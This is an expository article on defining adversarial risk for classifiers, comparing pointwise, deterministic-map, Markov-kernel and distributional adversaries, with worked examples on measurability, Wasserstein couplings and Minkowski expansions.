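# Defining adversarial risk with Markov kernels: randomised and deterministic adversaries compared

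## Adversarial risk and the probability concepts it needs

Adversarial risk is the expected loss of a classifier when an adversary may move each input a limited distance before the classifier labels it. A classifier here is any function that assigns each input one of finitely many labels, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a medical image. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, trace the idea to work on spam filters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recount that it became a large research subject after Szegedy and colleagues showed that classifiers could give different labels to two images that people could not tell apart.

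Researchers have not settled on one definition of adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found definitions based on enlarged sets, maps, Markov kernels (rules that move a point at random) and joint distributions. These definitions differ in which adversaries they allow and how they limit them, and some theoretical papers contain incorrect proofs because they did not specify these details. Comparing the definitions requires some notation and five concepts from probability theory.

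### From ordinary risk to the worst case

A labelled input is a pair (x, y), where x is a point in some space and y is a label from a finite set. A data distribution ρ over such pairs splits into the probability P(y) of each label and, for each label, a class distribution ρ_y from which x is drawn. The classes can overlap, so the same x may have label 0 on one draw and label 1 on another.

A loss function assigns a number to each labelled input, given the classifier: the worse the classifier's answer, the higher the number. The commonest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The ordinary risk of a classifier h is its average loss:

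R(h) = E[loss(x, y)] = Σ_y P(y) · E_{x∼ρ_y}[loss(x, y)].

With the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate.

A metric d and a budget ε limit the adversary. The metric gives the distance between any two inputs, and the budget is the greatest distance the adversary may move an input. For images, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the standard choice as a limit on the change in each pixel, so d(x, x′) is the largest change in any pixel. For strings of bits, d usually counts the positions at which two strings differ.

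The pointwise worst-case risk replaces the loss at x by the highest loss within reach of x:

R_sup(h) = E[ sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ ε} loss(x′, y) ].

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound. The formula uses it instead of a maximum because some losses come arbitrarily close to a highest value without reaching it. Because the supremum is inside the expectation, the adversary chooses x′ separately for each pair (x, y), after the pair is drawn. When ε = 0, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk. For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the formula assigns a penalty of 1 whenever the adversary can move the point into the opposite class, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes it.

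A threshold on the real line makes the formula concrete. Let both labels be equally likely, let class 0 be uniform on [0, 2] and class 1 uniform on [1, 3], and let h assign label 1 to every x ≥ 1.5 and label 0 to the rest. A class-0 input lands on the wrong side a quarter of the time, and so does a class-1 input, so the ordinary risk is 0.25. With budget ε the adversary can carry every class-0 input from 1.5 − ε upwards across the threshold, and every class-1 input below 1.5 + ε. Each class then has error probability (0.5 + ε)/2, and

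R_sup(h) = 0.25 + ε/2 for ε up to 1.5.

A budget of 0.5 already makes the classifier wrong half the time. A budget of 1.5 makes it wrong every time.

### Which label counts after the move

In the formula for R_sup, the adversary changes x to x′ but the label stays y, which was drawn with x. Other authors treat the label differently. Suppose for now that a function c gives the true label of every point. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what each one compares with h(x′), the classifier's prediction at the perturbed point. In each case, the risk is the probability that some x′ within ε of x meets the condition in the middle column.

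| Risk | The adversary succeeds if | Risk of a perfect classifier, h = c |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance, or constant-in-the-ball | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | can be positive |
| Error-region, or exact-in-the-ball | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | always zero |
| Prediction-change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | can be positive |

The second name in each of the first two rows comes from Gourdeau and colleagues. Pydi and Jog (2019) point out in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that corrupted-instance risk is R_sup with the 0-1 loss and y = c(x). This holds because the highest 0-1 loss within reach of x is 1 exactly when some reachable x′ has h(x′) ≠ c(x).

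The last column comes from replacing h with c. The error-region condition becomes c(x′) ≠ c(x′), which never holds. The corrupted-instance condition becomes c(x′) ≠ c(x), which holds for some x′ whenever the true boundary between the classes passes within reach of x. If x is uniform on [−1, 1] and the true label is 1 from zero upwards, the perfect classifier has corrupted-instance risk ε for every ε up to 1. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the label of a bit string records whether a chosen, non-empty set of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping one chosen bit always changes the label, so the true function, measured against itself, has corrupted-instance risk 1 when the adversary can flip a single bit. Pydi and Jog note in the 2022 paper that corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

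Error-region risk can be much higher than corrupted-instance risk, as an example using the kind of function Diochnos and colleagues studied shows. These functions output 1 when every bit in some list is 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of at least 100 bits, the true label is 1 when the first four bits are all 1, and the classifier outputs 1 only when the first 100 bits are all 1. The adversary may flip five bits. From any string, it can set the first four bits to 1 and, if the next 96 are all 1, change one of them to 0. The resulting string has true label 1 but predicted label 0, so the error-region risk is 1. The corrupted-instance risk is barely above 1/16, the share of strings whose original label is 1, because for almost all other strings the classifier still outputs 0 after any five flips, which matches the original label.

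Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, roughly because an adversarial example ought to be a point that the classifier gets wrong. Their argument is sound when c exists and can be consulted, but usually it can't be. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, therefore prefers the corrupted-instance loss, which uses the label of the original point. That label comes with the data, whereas the true class at a perturbed point is seldom accessible. Overlapping classes raise a more basic difficulty. In the threshold example, an input at 1.2 may belong to either class, so c(1.2) is undefined, but R_sup still makes sense.

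The two definitions agree when small perturbations never change the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. This condition is plausible for changes to an image that no human can perceive, and *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) links the practice of keeping the original label to that assumption. At larger budgets the condition fails, and R_sup then counts as errors some perturbations that changed the true class. Learning theorists currently accept this flaw. Hanneke and Shaeiri score every perturbed point against the original label, and the map, kernel and distributional definitions of the adversary also use that label.

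### Borel sets, measurable functions and push-forwards

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to sets in a chosen collection, usually the Borel sets. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes the Borel sets as the smallest collection that contains all open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. The half-line [1.5, ∞) is a Borel set because it is the complement of an open half-line. The set of all fractions is also a Borel set because it is a countable union of single points.

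A function is measurable if, for every Borel set B of outputs, the inputs it maps into B form a Borel set. The threshold classifier is measurable because the inputs with label 1 form [1.5, ∞) and those with label 0 form its complement, which are both Borel sets. An expectation is defined only for measurable functions, and the supremum inside R_sup can fail to be measurable even when the loss is measurable.

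Measurable functions also move distributions. If x has distribution α and T is a measurable map, the push-forward T#α is the distribution of T(x):

T#α(B) = α({x : T(x) ∈ B}).

Pushing forward a distribution on finitely many points by a map T moves the mass at each point x to T(x). For example, if the distribution has mass 0.5 at 0, 0.3 at 1 and 0.2 at 2, and T(x) = |x − 1|, then T maps 0 and 2 to 1, and maps 1 to 0. The push-forward therefore has mass 0.3 at 0 and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 at 1.

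For any bounded measurable function g, the average of g(T(x)) under α equals the average of g under T#α. An adversary that uses a map can therefore be studied either by following each input or by looking only at the shifted distribution. In the threshold example, suppose the adversary adds ε to every class-0 input and subtracts ε from every class-1 input. The push-forwards are uniform on [ε, 2 + ε] and [1 − ε, 3 − ε]. Each has mass (0.5 + ε)/2 on the wrong side of 1.5, so this simple map achieves the full adversarial risk of 0.25 + ε/2.

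A map cannot split the mass at a single point. If all of α sits at 0, then all of T#α sits at T(0), so no map can send half of the mass to −1 and half to 1.

### Couplings and the ∞-Wasserstein distance

A coupling of two distributions α and β is a joint distribution π of a pair (x, x′) in which x has distribution α and x′ has distribution β. It is a plan for turning α into β, and it may split the mass at one point among several points. For example, a coupling can send half of the mass at 0 to −1 and half to 1, which no map can do. Every map T gives a coupling of α and T#α, namely the distribution of (x, T(x)).

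Two fair coins with faces 0 and 1 can be coupled in many ways. Let q be the probability that both coins show 0. Because each coin is fair, the probability that both show 1 must also be q, and each of the two unequal outcomes must have probability 1/2 − q. Every q from 0 to 1/2 gives a coupling. The coins are independent at q = 1/4, always agree at q = 1/2 and always differ at q = 0.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ grades couplings by their longest move. For a coupling π, take the essential supremum of d(x, x′), the smallest number that the distance exceeds with probability zero. Then take the lowest value over all couplings:

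W∞(α, β) = inf_π ess sup_{(x, x′)∼π} d(x, x′).

At q = 0.49 the coins disagree 2% of the time, so the average distance is 0.02, but the essential supremum is still 1. The supremum drops to 0 only at q = 1/2, which is why two identical coins have W∞ = 0.

Peyré's example of shifting books along a shelf shows how the longest move can differ from the average move in a continuous case. Let α be uniform on [0, 2] and β uniform on [1, 3], the two classes of the threshold example. One plan moves every point 1 to the right. Another leaves [1, 2] in place and moves [0, 1] by 2, like moving books from the left end of a row to the right end. Both plans have an average move of 1, but the longest move is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The average move of any coupling is at least the difference between the means, which is 1, so the longest move is also at least 1. The first plan attains this bound,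 so W∞(α, β) = 1.

The distance can also be written without couplings, as the smallest δ > 0 such that α(A) ≤ β(A^δ) for every Borel set A, where A^δ contains all points within distance δ of A. Mass that starts in A has to end up near A, so a single set can be enough to show that two distributions are far apart. For the two uniform distributions, the set A = [0, 1] has mass 1/2 under α, while A^δ has mass δ/2 under β when δ ≤ 2, so δ must be at least 1.

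W∞ is linked to an adversary with a budget because W∞(α, β) ≤ ε if and only if some coupling of α and β has d(x, x′) ≤ ε with probability 1. The "if" half follows immediately from the definition. The "only if" half needs an argument, because there might be no coupling that attains the infimum. On a complete metric space with a countable dense subset, which covers the usual Euclidean spaces, the proofs of Pydi and Jog (2019) and of Peyré together run as follows.

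1. For every n there is a coupling π_n under which the distance is at most ε + 1/n with probability 1.
2. All the π_n share the same two marginals, α and β. Given any δ > 0, some compact set E holds more than 1 − δ/2 of the mass of each, so every π_n puts less than δ outside E × E. No mass escapes to infinity along the sequence.
3. By Prokhorov's theorem a subsequence then converges weakly to a limit π, which is again a coupling of α and β.
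4. For any η > 0 the pairs with d(x, x′) ≤ ε + η form a closed set, and π_n gives this set probability 1 once n is large. A weak limit cannot lose mass from a closed set, so π gives it probability 1 too. Letting η shrink to 0 through a countable sequence leaves d(x, x′) ≤ ε with probability 1 under π.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) gives the same criterion for any two finite measures of equal total mass, so it can be applied to a class distribution weighted by its label probability.

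### Four models of the adversary

These concepts are enough to state the four competing definitions of adversarial risk. The pointwise adversary takes the highest loss within ε of each labelled input separately, which gives R_sup. The map adversary uses a measurable function to send each labelled input to a single point within ε of it, and R_map is the highest risk such functions can cause. The kernel adversary draws the perturbed input at random from within ε of the original, using a distribution that depends on the input and its label, and R_kernel is the highest risk it can cause. The distributional adversary replaces each class distribution with another within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε, which gives R_dist.

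In the threshold example, a simple shift was enough to raise R_map to R_sup. It is much less obvious whether all four definitions give the same value for every loss and data distribution, particularly when a class has mass concentrated at single points or the supremum is not measurable.

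## Writing down a randomised adversary as a Markov kernel

Of the four adversaries, the one that uses maps is the easiest to write down. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, considered two labels and gave the adversary one measurable function for each. The function f_y sends an input x with label y to the point f_y(x), so class y ends up with the push-forward distribution f_y#ρ_y. For any finite set of labels, the highest risk such an adversary can cause is

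R_map(h) = sup_f Σ_y P(y) · E_{x∼ρ_y}[loss(f_y(x), y)].

The supremum runs over all families of measurable functions f_y such that d(x, f_y(x)) ≤ ε with probability 1. For CIFAR, a standard dataset of small colour images, Pinot and colleagues give a typical budget ε of 0.031 when d is the largest change in any pixel, and 0.4 to 0.8 when d is Euclidean distance.

A map cannot split the mass at a point, so this definition excludes an adversary that tosses a coin to choose between two destinations. A Markov kernel allows this randomness by replacing the point f_y(x) with a probability distribution over points.

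### The definition

Pydi and Jog first defined the risk from an adversary that moves data points as R_sup, without kernels, in a preprint dated December 2019. They presented the work at ICML in 2020. The full kernel definition appears in the journal version, published in the IEEE Transactions on Information Theory in September 2021.

In the journal version, Pydi and Jog give the adversary one kernel κ_y for each label y. The kernel takes a point x and a Borel set A and returns a number κ_{y,x}(A), the probability that an input at x with label y lands in A. It must satisfy two conditions:

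1. For every x, the function A ↦ κ_{y,x}(A) is a probability measure.
2. For every Borel set A, the function x ↦ κ_{y,x}(A) is measurable.

Condition 1 requires the adversary to have a probability distribution over destinations at each point x. Condition 2 restricts how that distribution can vary with x. Uniform noise on the real line satisfies both. If the adversary draws x′ uniformly from [x − ε, x + ε], then κ_x(A) is the length of the part of A inside that interval, divided by 2ε. Shifting x by a small amount t changes κ_x(A) by at most t/ε, so κ_x(A) is a continuous function of x and hence measurable.

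Condition 2 can fail even when every lottery is a valid probability measure. Let S be a non-Borel subset of [0, ε/2), and suppose the adversary leaves the points of S in place and moves every other point right by ε. Each lottery then puts all its mass on one point. But the inputs that land in [0, ε/2) are those in S together with those in [−ε, −ε/2), and this union is not Borel. The probability of landing in [0, ε/2) may therefore be undefined.

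With both conditions in place, the kernels and the data distribution determine a joint law of the original input, its label and the perturbed input. Nature draws y with probability P(y) and x from ρ_y, and the adversary then draws x′ from κ_{y,x}. For Borel sets A and B,

Pr(label y, x ∈ A, x′ ∈ B) = P(y) · ∫_A κ_{y,x}(B) ρ_y(dx).

Condition 2 ensures that the integral is well defined. Setting A to the whole space gives the distribution of the perturbed inputs in class y, which is the average of the distributions κ_{y,x} over x.

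The budget requires that, under this joint law, the essential supremum of d(x, x′) is at most ε for every label y of positive probability, which means that d(x, x′) ≤ ε with probability 1. The probability that the distance exceeds ε is the average over x of the mass that κ_{y,x} puts further than ε from x. This mass is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for almost every x. The budget therefore holds exactly when, for each such y, κ_{y,x} puts all its mass within ε of x for almost every x in class y.

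Let K_ε be the collection of all kernel families (κ_y) within budget. The risk from the kernel adversary is

R_kernel(h) = sup_{κ ∈ K_ε} E[loss(x′, y)],

where the expectation is over the joint law of (x, y, x′) that κ produces. Written out in full, it is

R_kernel(h) = sup_{κ ∈ K_ε} Σ_y P(y) · ∫ ( ∫ loss(x′, y) κ_{y,x}(dx′) ) ρ_y(dx).

The adversary can always leave every point in place, so R_kernel is never below the ordinary risk. When ε = 0 it has no other option, so the two risks are equal.

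Many kernels within budget do not raise the risk. In the earlier example, the classifier's threshold is 1.5, class 0 is uniform on [0, 2] and class 1 is uniform on [1, 3]. Suppose the adversary adds uniform noise from [−ε, ε] to every input, with ε at most 0.5. The noise moves equal amounts of class-0 mass across the threshold in each direction, and the same is true for class 1. The risk therefore stays at 0.25, while shifting every point towards the threshold raises it to 0.25 + ε/2. The supremum in the definition picks out the most harmful way of moving the points, which may be deterministic.

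### Two reasons for using kernels

Pydi and Jog give two reasons for the definition. The first is that the supremum inside R_sup may not be measurable. The kernel definition avoids this problem by taking the supremum outside the expectation. Each kernel gives a joint law, under which a measurable, non-negative loss has an expectation (possibly infinite), and R_kernel is the supremum of these expectations. The second reason is that a real adversary might choose its perturbations at random.

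Measurability alone doesn't favour kernels over maps. The formula for R_map also has its supremum outside the expectation, and Pydi and Jog (2022) present measurable maps as one way to avoid the measurability problem, though they describe the kernel definition as more general. The case for kernels therefore depends on randomisation and any mathematical convenience it brings.

### Every map is a kernel

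Any measurable map f_y gives a kernel κ_{y,x} = δ_{f_y(x)}, where δ_z assigns probability 1 to every set that contains z and 0 to every other set. This construction is standard wherever kernels appear. For instance, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) uses it to bring many kinds of data corruption into a single framework.

Condition 1 holds because δ_z is a probability measure. For condition 2, fix a Borel set A. Then

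κ_{y,x}(A) = 1 if f_y(x) ∈ A, and 0 otherwise.

As a function of x, this probability is the indicator of the set of points that f_y sends into A, so it is measurable exactly when that set is Borel. By definition, f_y is measurable when this holds for every Borel set A, so the one-point lotteries form a kernel if and only if f_y is measurable.

Under such a kernel, x′ = f_y(x) with probability 1. The budget condition becomes d(x, f_y(x)) ≤ ε with probability 1, and the expected loss becomes the expected loss at f_y(x). The kernel adversary can therefore use every map available to the adversary of Pinot and colleagues, with the same budget and effect, so R_map(h) ≤ R_kernel(h) for every classifier h. Pinot and colleagues worked with two labels, subsets of Euclidean space and the 0-1 loss. Pydi and Jog allow any finite number of labels and a general loss, and the journal version takes the inputs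 from a separable Hilbert space, which can be any Euclidean space.

### A finite example

On a finite set of points, every subset is a Borel set, so condition 2 holds automatically. A kernel is then a table with one row for each starting point and one column for each destination. The entries are non-negative and every row sums to one.

Suppose there is a single label and the inputs are the points 0, 1 and 2 on the line, with budget ε = 1.

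| Point | Probability | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The loss could be the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels. With no attack, the risk is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26.

Within its budget, the adversary can move 0 to 1 but not to 2, 1 to any point, and 2 to 1 but not to 0. Two entries of the table must therefore be zero. If the adversary chooses uniformly among the points within reach, the table is as follows.

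| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | Expected loss after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |

Averaging the last column over the starting points gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.29. The distribution after the attack gives the same answer, since the three points now have masses 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, and 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.29. The random moves raise the risk only slightly because the mass they bring to point 2, where the loss is highest, only replaces the mass they take away from it.

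A map is a table with a single 1 in each row. The adversary has two choices for the point 0, three for 1 and two for 2, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 maps stay within budget. The adversary's best map sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, and leaves 2 in place. Half the mass is then at 1 and half at 2, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60.

### Why no table beats the best map

Write p(x) for the probability of x and K(x, x′) for the entry of the table in row x and column x′. The risk is

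R(K) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_{x′} K(x, x′) · loss(x′).

This expression is linear in the entries of K, so if the adversary uses table K with probability t and table L otherwise, the risk is t · R(K) + (1 − t) · R(L).

Every table is also a mixture of maps. If the adversary chooses a destination for each starting point in advance, independently and with the probabilities in that point's row, the result is a random map that equals f with probability K(0, f(0)) × K(1, f(1)) × K(2, f(2)). Each starting point goes to each destination with the probability in its row, so the mixture reproduces the table. For the uniform table, each of the 12 maps has weight 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

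Cao, McLaren and Plosker (2019), in *Centrosymmetric Stochastic Matrices*, prove the same fact with a procedure that usually needs fewer maps. It removes one map at a time:

1. Choose one positive entry in each row. The chosen positions define a map.
2. Take the smallest chosen entry as the weight of that map, and subtract it from every chosen entry.
3. Repeat with what remains until the table is empty.

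Each subtraction takes the same amount from every row, so the row sums stay equal. It also turns at least one positive entry into zero, so the procedure must end. The procedure selects only positive entries, so every map uses only moves that have positive probability in the original table and stays within budget. Choosing the leftmost positive entry each time gives four maps for the uniform table.

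| Weight | 0 goes to | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |

The weighted average of the four risks is 0.29, as it should be.

Because the risk is linear, the risk of any table is a weighted average of the risks of maps within budget. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no table causes a risk above 0.60, and R_kernel = R_map = 0.60. In this example, each starting point has a single most harmful destination, so any table that differs from the best map, including any that randomises, puts some mass on a less harmful destination and has a risk strictly below 0.60.

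With several labels, the adversary has a separate table for each one. The total risk is the sum over labels of P(y) times the risk of that label's table, so the argument applies to each table separately.

A version of the mixture argument also holds on infinite spaces. The randomisation lemma, which *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) describes as a pivotal result from measure theory, covers every Markov kernel into a standard Borel space, such as any complete separable metric space. For any such kernel κ, there is a measurable function g such that g(x, u) has distribution κ_x when u is uniform on [0, 1]. Each fixed u gives an ordinary measurable map x ↦ g(x, u), so the adversary chooses a map at random by drawing u.

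*The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) proves the lemma with quantile functions. By a theorem of Kuratowski, the destinations can be treated as points of a closed subset of the real line, and g(x, u) is the smallest s for which κ_x((−∞, s]) ≥ u. In the finite example, values of u up to 1/3 give the first map in the table above, values from 1/3 to 1/2 the second, values from 1/2 to 2/3 the third, and larger values the fourth. A single random number shared by all the starting points is therefore enough to reproduce the whole kernel. Extending the risk bound to infinite spaces then requires checking that almost all of these maps respect the budget.

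### Splitting the mass at a point

A kernel can divide the mass at a single point between several destinations. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example with inputs on the real line, two equally likely labels and a budget of 1. All inputs with label −1 are at 0. Half of the inputs with label +1 are at −1 and the other half are at 1.

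An adversary that tosses a fair coin can send half of the mass at 0 to −1 and the other half to 1. The perturbed inputs with label −1 then have exactly the same distribution as the unperturbed inputs with label +1, which no deterministic map can achieve because it sends all of the mass at 0 to a single point.

The extra freedom does not necessarily strengthen the attack on a particular classifier. Meunier and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns the label +1 to points below −1/2 and −1 to the rest. An adversary can make it wrong every time by sending 0 to −1, sending −1 to 0 and leaving 1 where it is. If the adversary instead sends half the mass at 0 to −1 and half to 1, the classifier labels the second half correctly, and the risk falls from 1 to 3/4. Splitting the mass becomes useful when the adversary must choose an attack before it knows which classifier it will face.

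Allowing splits also makes the set of attacks convex. A pointwise mixture of two kernels within budget is also a kernel within budget, whereas an equal mixture of two different maps is not a map. The kernel adversary therefore maximises a linear function over a convex set. In the finite example, this set is a four-dimensional solid with the 12 maps at its corners, and a linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner.

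### Common mistakes in the definition

Small changes to the wording can produce a different adversary:

- **Leaving out the label.** With one kernel κ_x for all labels, the adversary must treat inputs at the same point alike. In the threshold example it needs to push class 0 to the right and class 1 to the left, including on [1, 2], where the classes overlap, so an adversary that cannot see the label may be weaker.
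- **Letting the label change.** If the kernel moves the pair (x, y) to a new pair (x′, y′), the definition must also require y′ = y. Meunier and colleagues, who describe the attack as a joint distribution over two such pairs, state this condition explicitly. Without it, the adversary could make every answer wrong under the 0-1 loss simply by changing the labels.
- **Bounding only the average distance.** An average budget of 1 in the finite example would let the adversary send all the mass at 0 to 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. That move alone raises the risk to 0.76, well above the correct 0.60.
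- **Using noise with unbounded tails.** Normally distributed noise exceeds any finite ε with positive probability, however small its standard deviation. It is never within the budget unless the adversary truncates it.
- **Omitting "almost surely".** Demanding d(x, x′) ≤ ε at every x doesn't change the value of R_kernel, because the adversary can leave points in place on any exceptional set of probability zero. It does cause trouble in proofs. Pydi and Jog, for example, recover a kernel from a coupling, and a coupling determines the kernel only up to a set of starting points with probability zero.
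- **Using the wrong measure for "almost surely".** Pinot and colleagues write the budget as an essential supremum over the input space but do not name the measure. It has to be the class distribution ρ_y. If it were length on the real line, the budget would not restrict the finite example at all, because the points 0, 1 and 2 have total length zero. The adversary could then send everything to 2 and cause a risk of 1.

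## Checking that the risk is well defined

R_sup averages the highest loss within reach of each input, and this average exists only if the highest loss is a measurable function of the input. It is measurable when the adversary has countably many options. The supremum of measurable losses f_1, f_2, … exceeds t exactly where at least one of them exceeds t, and this set is a countable union of Borel sets. But a ball in Euclidean space contains uncountably many points, and an uncountable union of Borel sets need not be Borel, since every set is a union of single points. The highest loss may therefore not be Borel measurable even when the loss is.

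### Expanding the error region

For the 0-1 loss and two labels, the question reduces to one about sets. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. The classifier is wrong about class 0 inside A and wrong about class 1 inside the complement A^c. The adversary can turn a class-0 input x into an error exactly when some point of A lies within ε of x. These inputs form the Minkowski expansion of A, which is the union of all closed balls of radius ε centred at points of A:

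A^⊕ε = {x : d(x, a) ≤ ε for some a in A}.

The risk is then the probability of two expanded error regions:

R_sup(h) = P(0) · ρ_0(A^⊕ε) + P(1) · ρ_1((A^c)^⊕ε).

For the earlier classifier with threshold 1.5, A is [1.5, ∞) and its expansion is [1.5 − ε, ∞), which has probability (0.5 + ε)/2 under class 0, as before.

Pydi and Jog show that the same question arises for general losses. The highest loss within reach of x exceeds t exactly when x lies in the Minkowski expansion of the set where the loss exceeds t. R_sup is therefore well defined whenever these expansions are measurable for every t.

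Two other expansions are easier to measure. Both use the distance from x to A, which is the infimum of d(x, a) over all a in A.

| Expansion | Contains x if | Expansion of (0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Open | the distance from x to A is below ε | (−ε, 1 + ε) |
| Minkowski | some point of A is within ε of x | (−ε, 1 + ε] |
| Closed | the distance from x to A is at most ε | [−ε, 1 + ε] |

The open expansion is always open and the closed expansion is always closed, so both are Borel. The Minkowski expansion contains the open one and lies inside the closed one. It is the only one of the three that matches the adversary's budget exactly, but it may not be Borel.

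### A Borel set whose expansion is not Borel

In *On the existence and uniqueness of p-harmonious functions*, Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman (2012) give an example, which they credit to Tapani Hyttinen, of a Borel function on three-dimensional space whose supremum over closed balls is not Borel. They met this problem in a game where players move a token within a ball of fixed radius. Pydi and Jog adapted the example to adversarial risk. It relies on the classical fact that a Borel subset of a square can have a non-Borel projection onto one side. The construction bends the square so that expanding the set has the same effect as projecting it.

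1. Choose a Borel set S in the square [−ε, ε]² whose projection S_1, the set of first coordinates of its points, is not Borel.
2. Lift each point (x_1, x_2) of S to the point (x_1, x_2, √(ε² − x_2²)). The lifted points form a set A on a half-cylinder of radius ε around the first axis. A is Borel because it is the intersection of a closed half-cylinder with the Borel set of all points whose first two coordinates lie in S.
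3. The distance from a point (t, 0, 0) on the axis to a lifted point is √((x_1 − t)² + ε²). This is at most ε only if x_1 = t.
4. The point (t, 0, 0) therefore lies in A^⊕ε exactly when t is in S_1. If A^⊕ε were Borel, its intersection with the axis would be Borel too, and so would S_1, which contradicts the choice of S.

Suppose a classifier labels A as 1 and everything else as 0, and class 0 is uniform on the interval from −ε to ε on the axis. The risk for class 0 should be the share of this interval that S_1 occupies. But if the distribution assigns probabilities only to Borel sets, the probability of S_1 is undefined.

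The example works only if the budget equals the radius of the cylinder. With a smaller budget, the adversary cannot move any point of the axis into A. With a slightly larger one, it can do so from every t within some positive distance of S_1, and these points form a Borel set.

This is because every Minkowski expansion on a line is a Borel set. It is a union of closed intervals of length 2ε, and any such union is an open set plus at most countably many endpoints. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* attributes to Pydi and Jog a counterexample in every dimension above one, but the construction above needs three dimensions.

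### Why the kernel definition still gives a number

R_kernel is well defined even in this example because its supremum is outside the expectation. Each kernel within budget moves a definite share of class 0 into A, and taking a supremum of numbers doesn't require measurability. For the same reason, R_kernel, R_map and R_dist are well defined for every non-negative Borel loss.

The kernel adversary avoids having to measure the expansion A^⊕ε when it is not a Borel set. For any given kernel, the starting points from which it reaches A with positive probability form a Borel set, and apart from a set of probability zero they all lie in A^⊕ε. Different kernels attack from different Borel subsets of the expansion, and whether these subsets together account for its full probability depends on whether the adversary can choose destinations measurably.

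The kernel definition leaves open how its risk relates to R_sup. Meunier and colleagues point out that, because of the measurability problem, Pydi and Jog did not settle this relation when they introduced kernels. Anyone who wants to compare the two risks still has to show that R_sup is well defined.

### Losses that need no repair

Meunier and colleagues assume that closed balls are compact, as they are in Euclidean space, and that the loss is bounded, Borel and upper semi-continuous. The loss then attains its maximum on every closed ball, so the highest loss within reach of x is at least t exactly when x lies in the Minkowski expansion of the set where the loss is at least t. That set is closed because the loss is upper semi-continuous, and its expansion is closed because the balls are compact. The highest loss within reach of x is therefore a Borel function of x.

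This restriction affects how the 0-1 loss treats ties. Meunier and colleagues use labels −1 and +1 and a continuous score f, and count an error whenever y · f(x) ≤ 0, so an input with score zero is an error for both labels. For the threshold classifier, f(x) = x − 1.5, so the point 1.5 becomes an error for class 1, although the original classifier labels it correctly. This convention would raise the risk if class 1 had positive probability at exactly 1.5 + ε, but it makes no difference with the example's uniform classes.

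A weaker condition than upper semi-continuity is enough for measurability. Pydi and Jog prove that the expansion of a countable union of sets is the union of their expansions. In Euclidean space, every closed set is a countable union of compact sets, and the expansion of a compact set is closed. The expansion of any countable union of closed sets is therefore Borel.

Such unions include all open sets, all closed sets and anything built from finitely many of them by unions, intersections and complements. They therefore include the error regions of any classifier that computes a continuous score for each label and picks the label with the highest score, breaking ties in any fixed order. Neural networks with continuous activation functions work this way, so R_sup is well defined for them without modification. The measurability problem matters mainly for theorems about all classifiers, such as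 results on the lowest risk any classifier can achieve.

### Completing the data distribution

The usual fix for arbitrary Borel classifiers is to extend the distribution to more sets. The completion of a distribution assigns a probability to every set that lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. A set is universally measurable if the completion of every finite Borel measure assigns it a value.

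Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that the Minkowski expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable in any complete separable metric space. Their argument reverses the idea behind the counterexample and treats every expansion as a projection:

1. The pairs (x, a) with d(x, a) ≤ ε form a closed set.
2. The pairs whose second point lies in A form a Borel set, so the intersection of the two sets is Borel.
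3. Projecting this intersection onto the first coordinate gives exactly A^⊕ε.

A projection is continuous, and a continuous image of a Borel set is analytic. Analytic sets need not be Borel, but they are universally measurable. In the counterexample, the completed uniform distribution therefore assigns a probability to S_1, and R_sup has a value.

The completion has few drawbacks if the classifier stays Borel and only the integral changes. Restricting the search to Borel classifiers doesn't raise the lowest achievable risk, at least in Euclidean space. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) prove that some Borel classifier attains the optimum if classifiers may assign probabilities to labels. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) gives the corresponding two-class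 result for classifiers that pick a single label.

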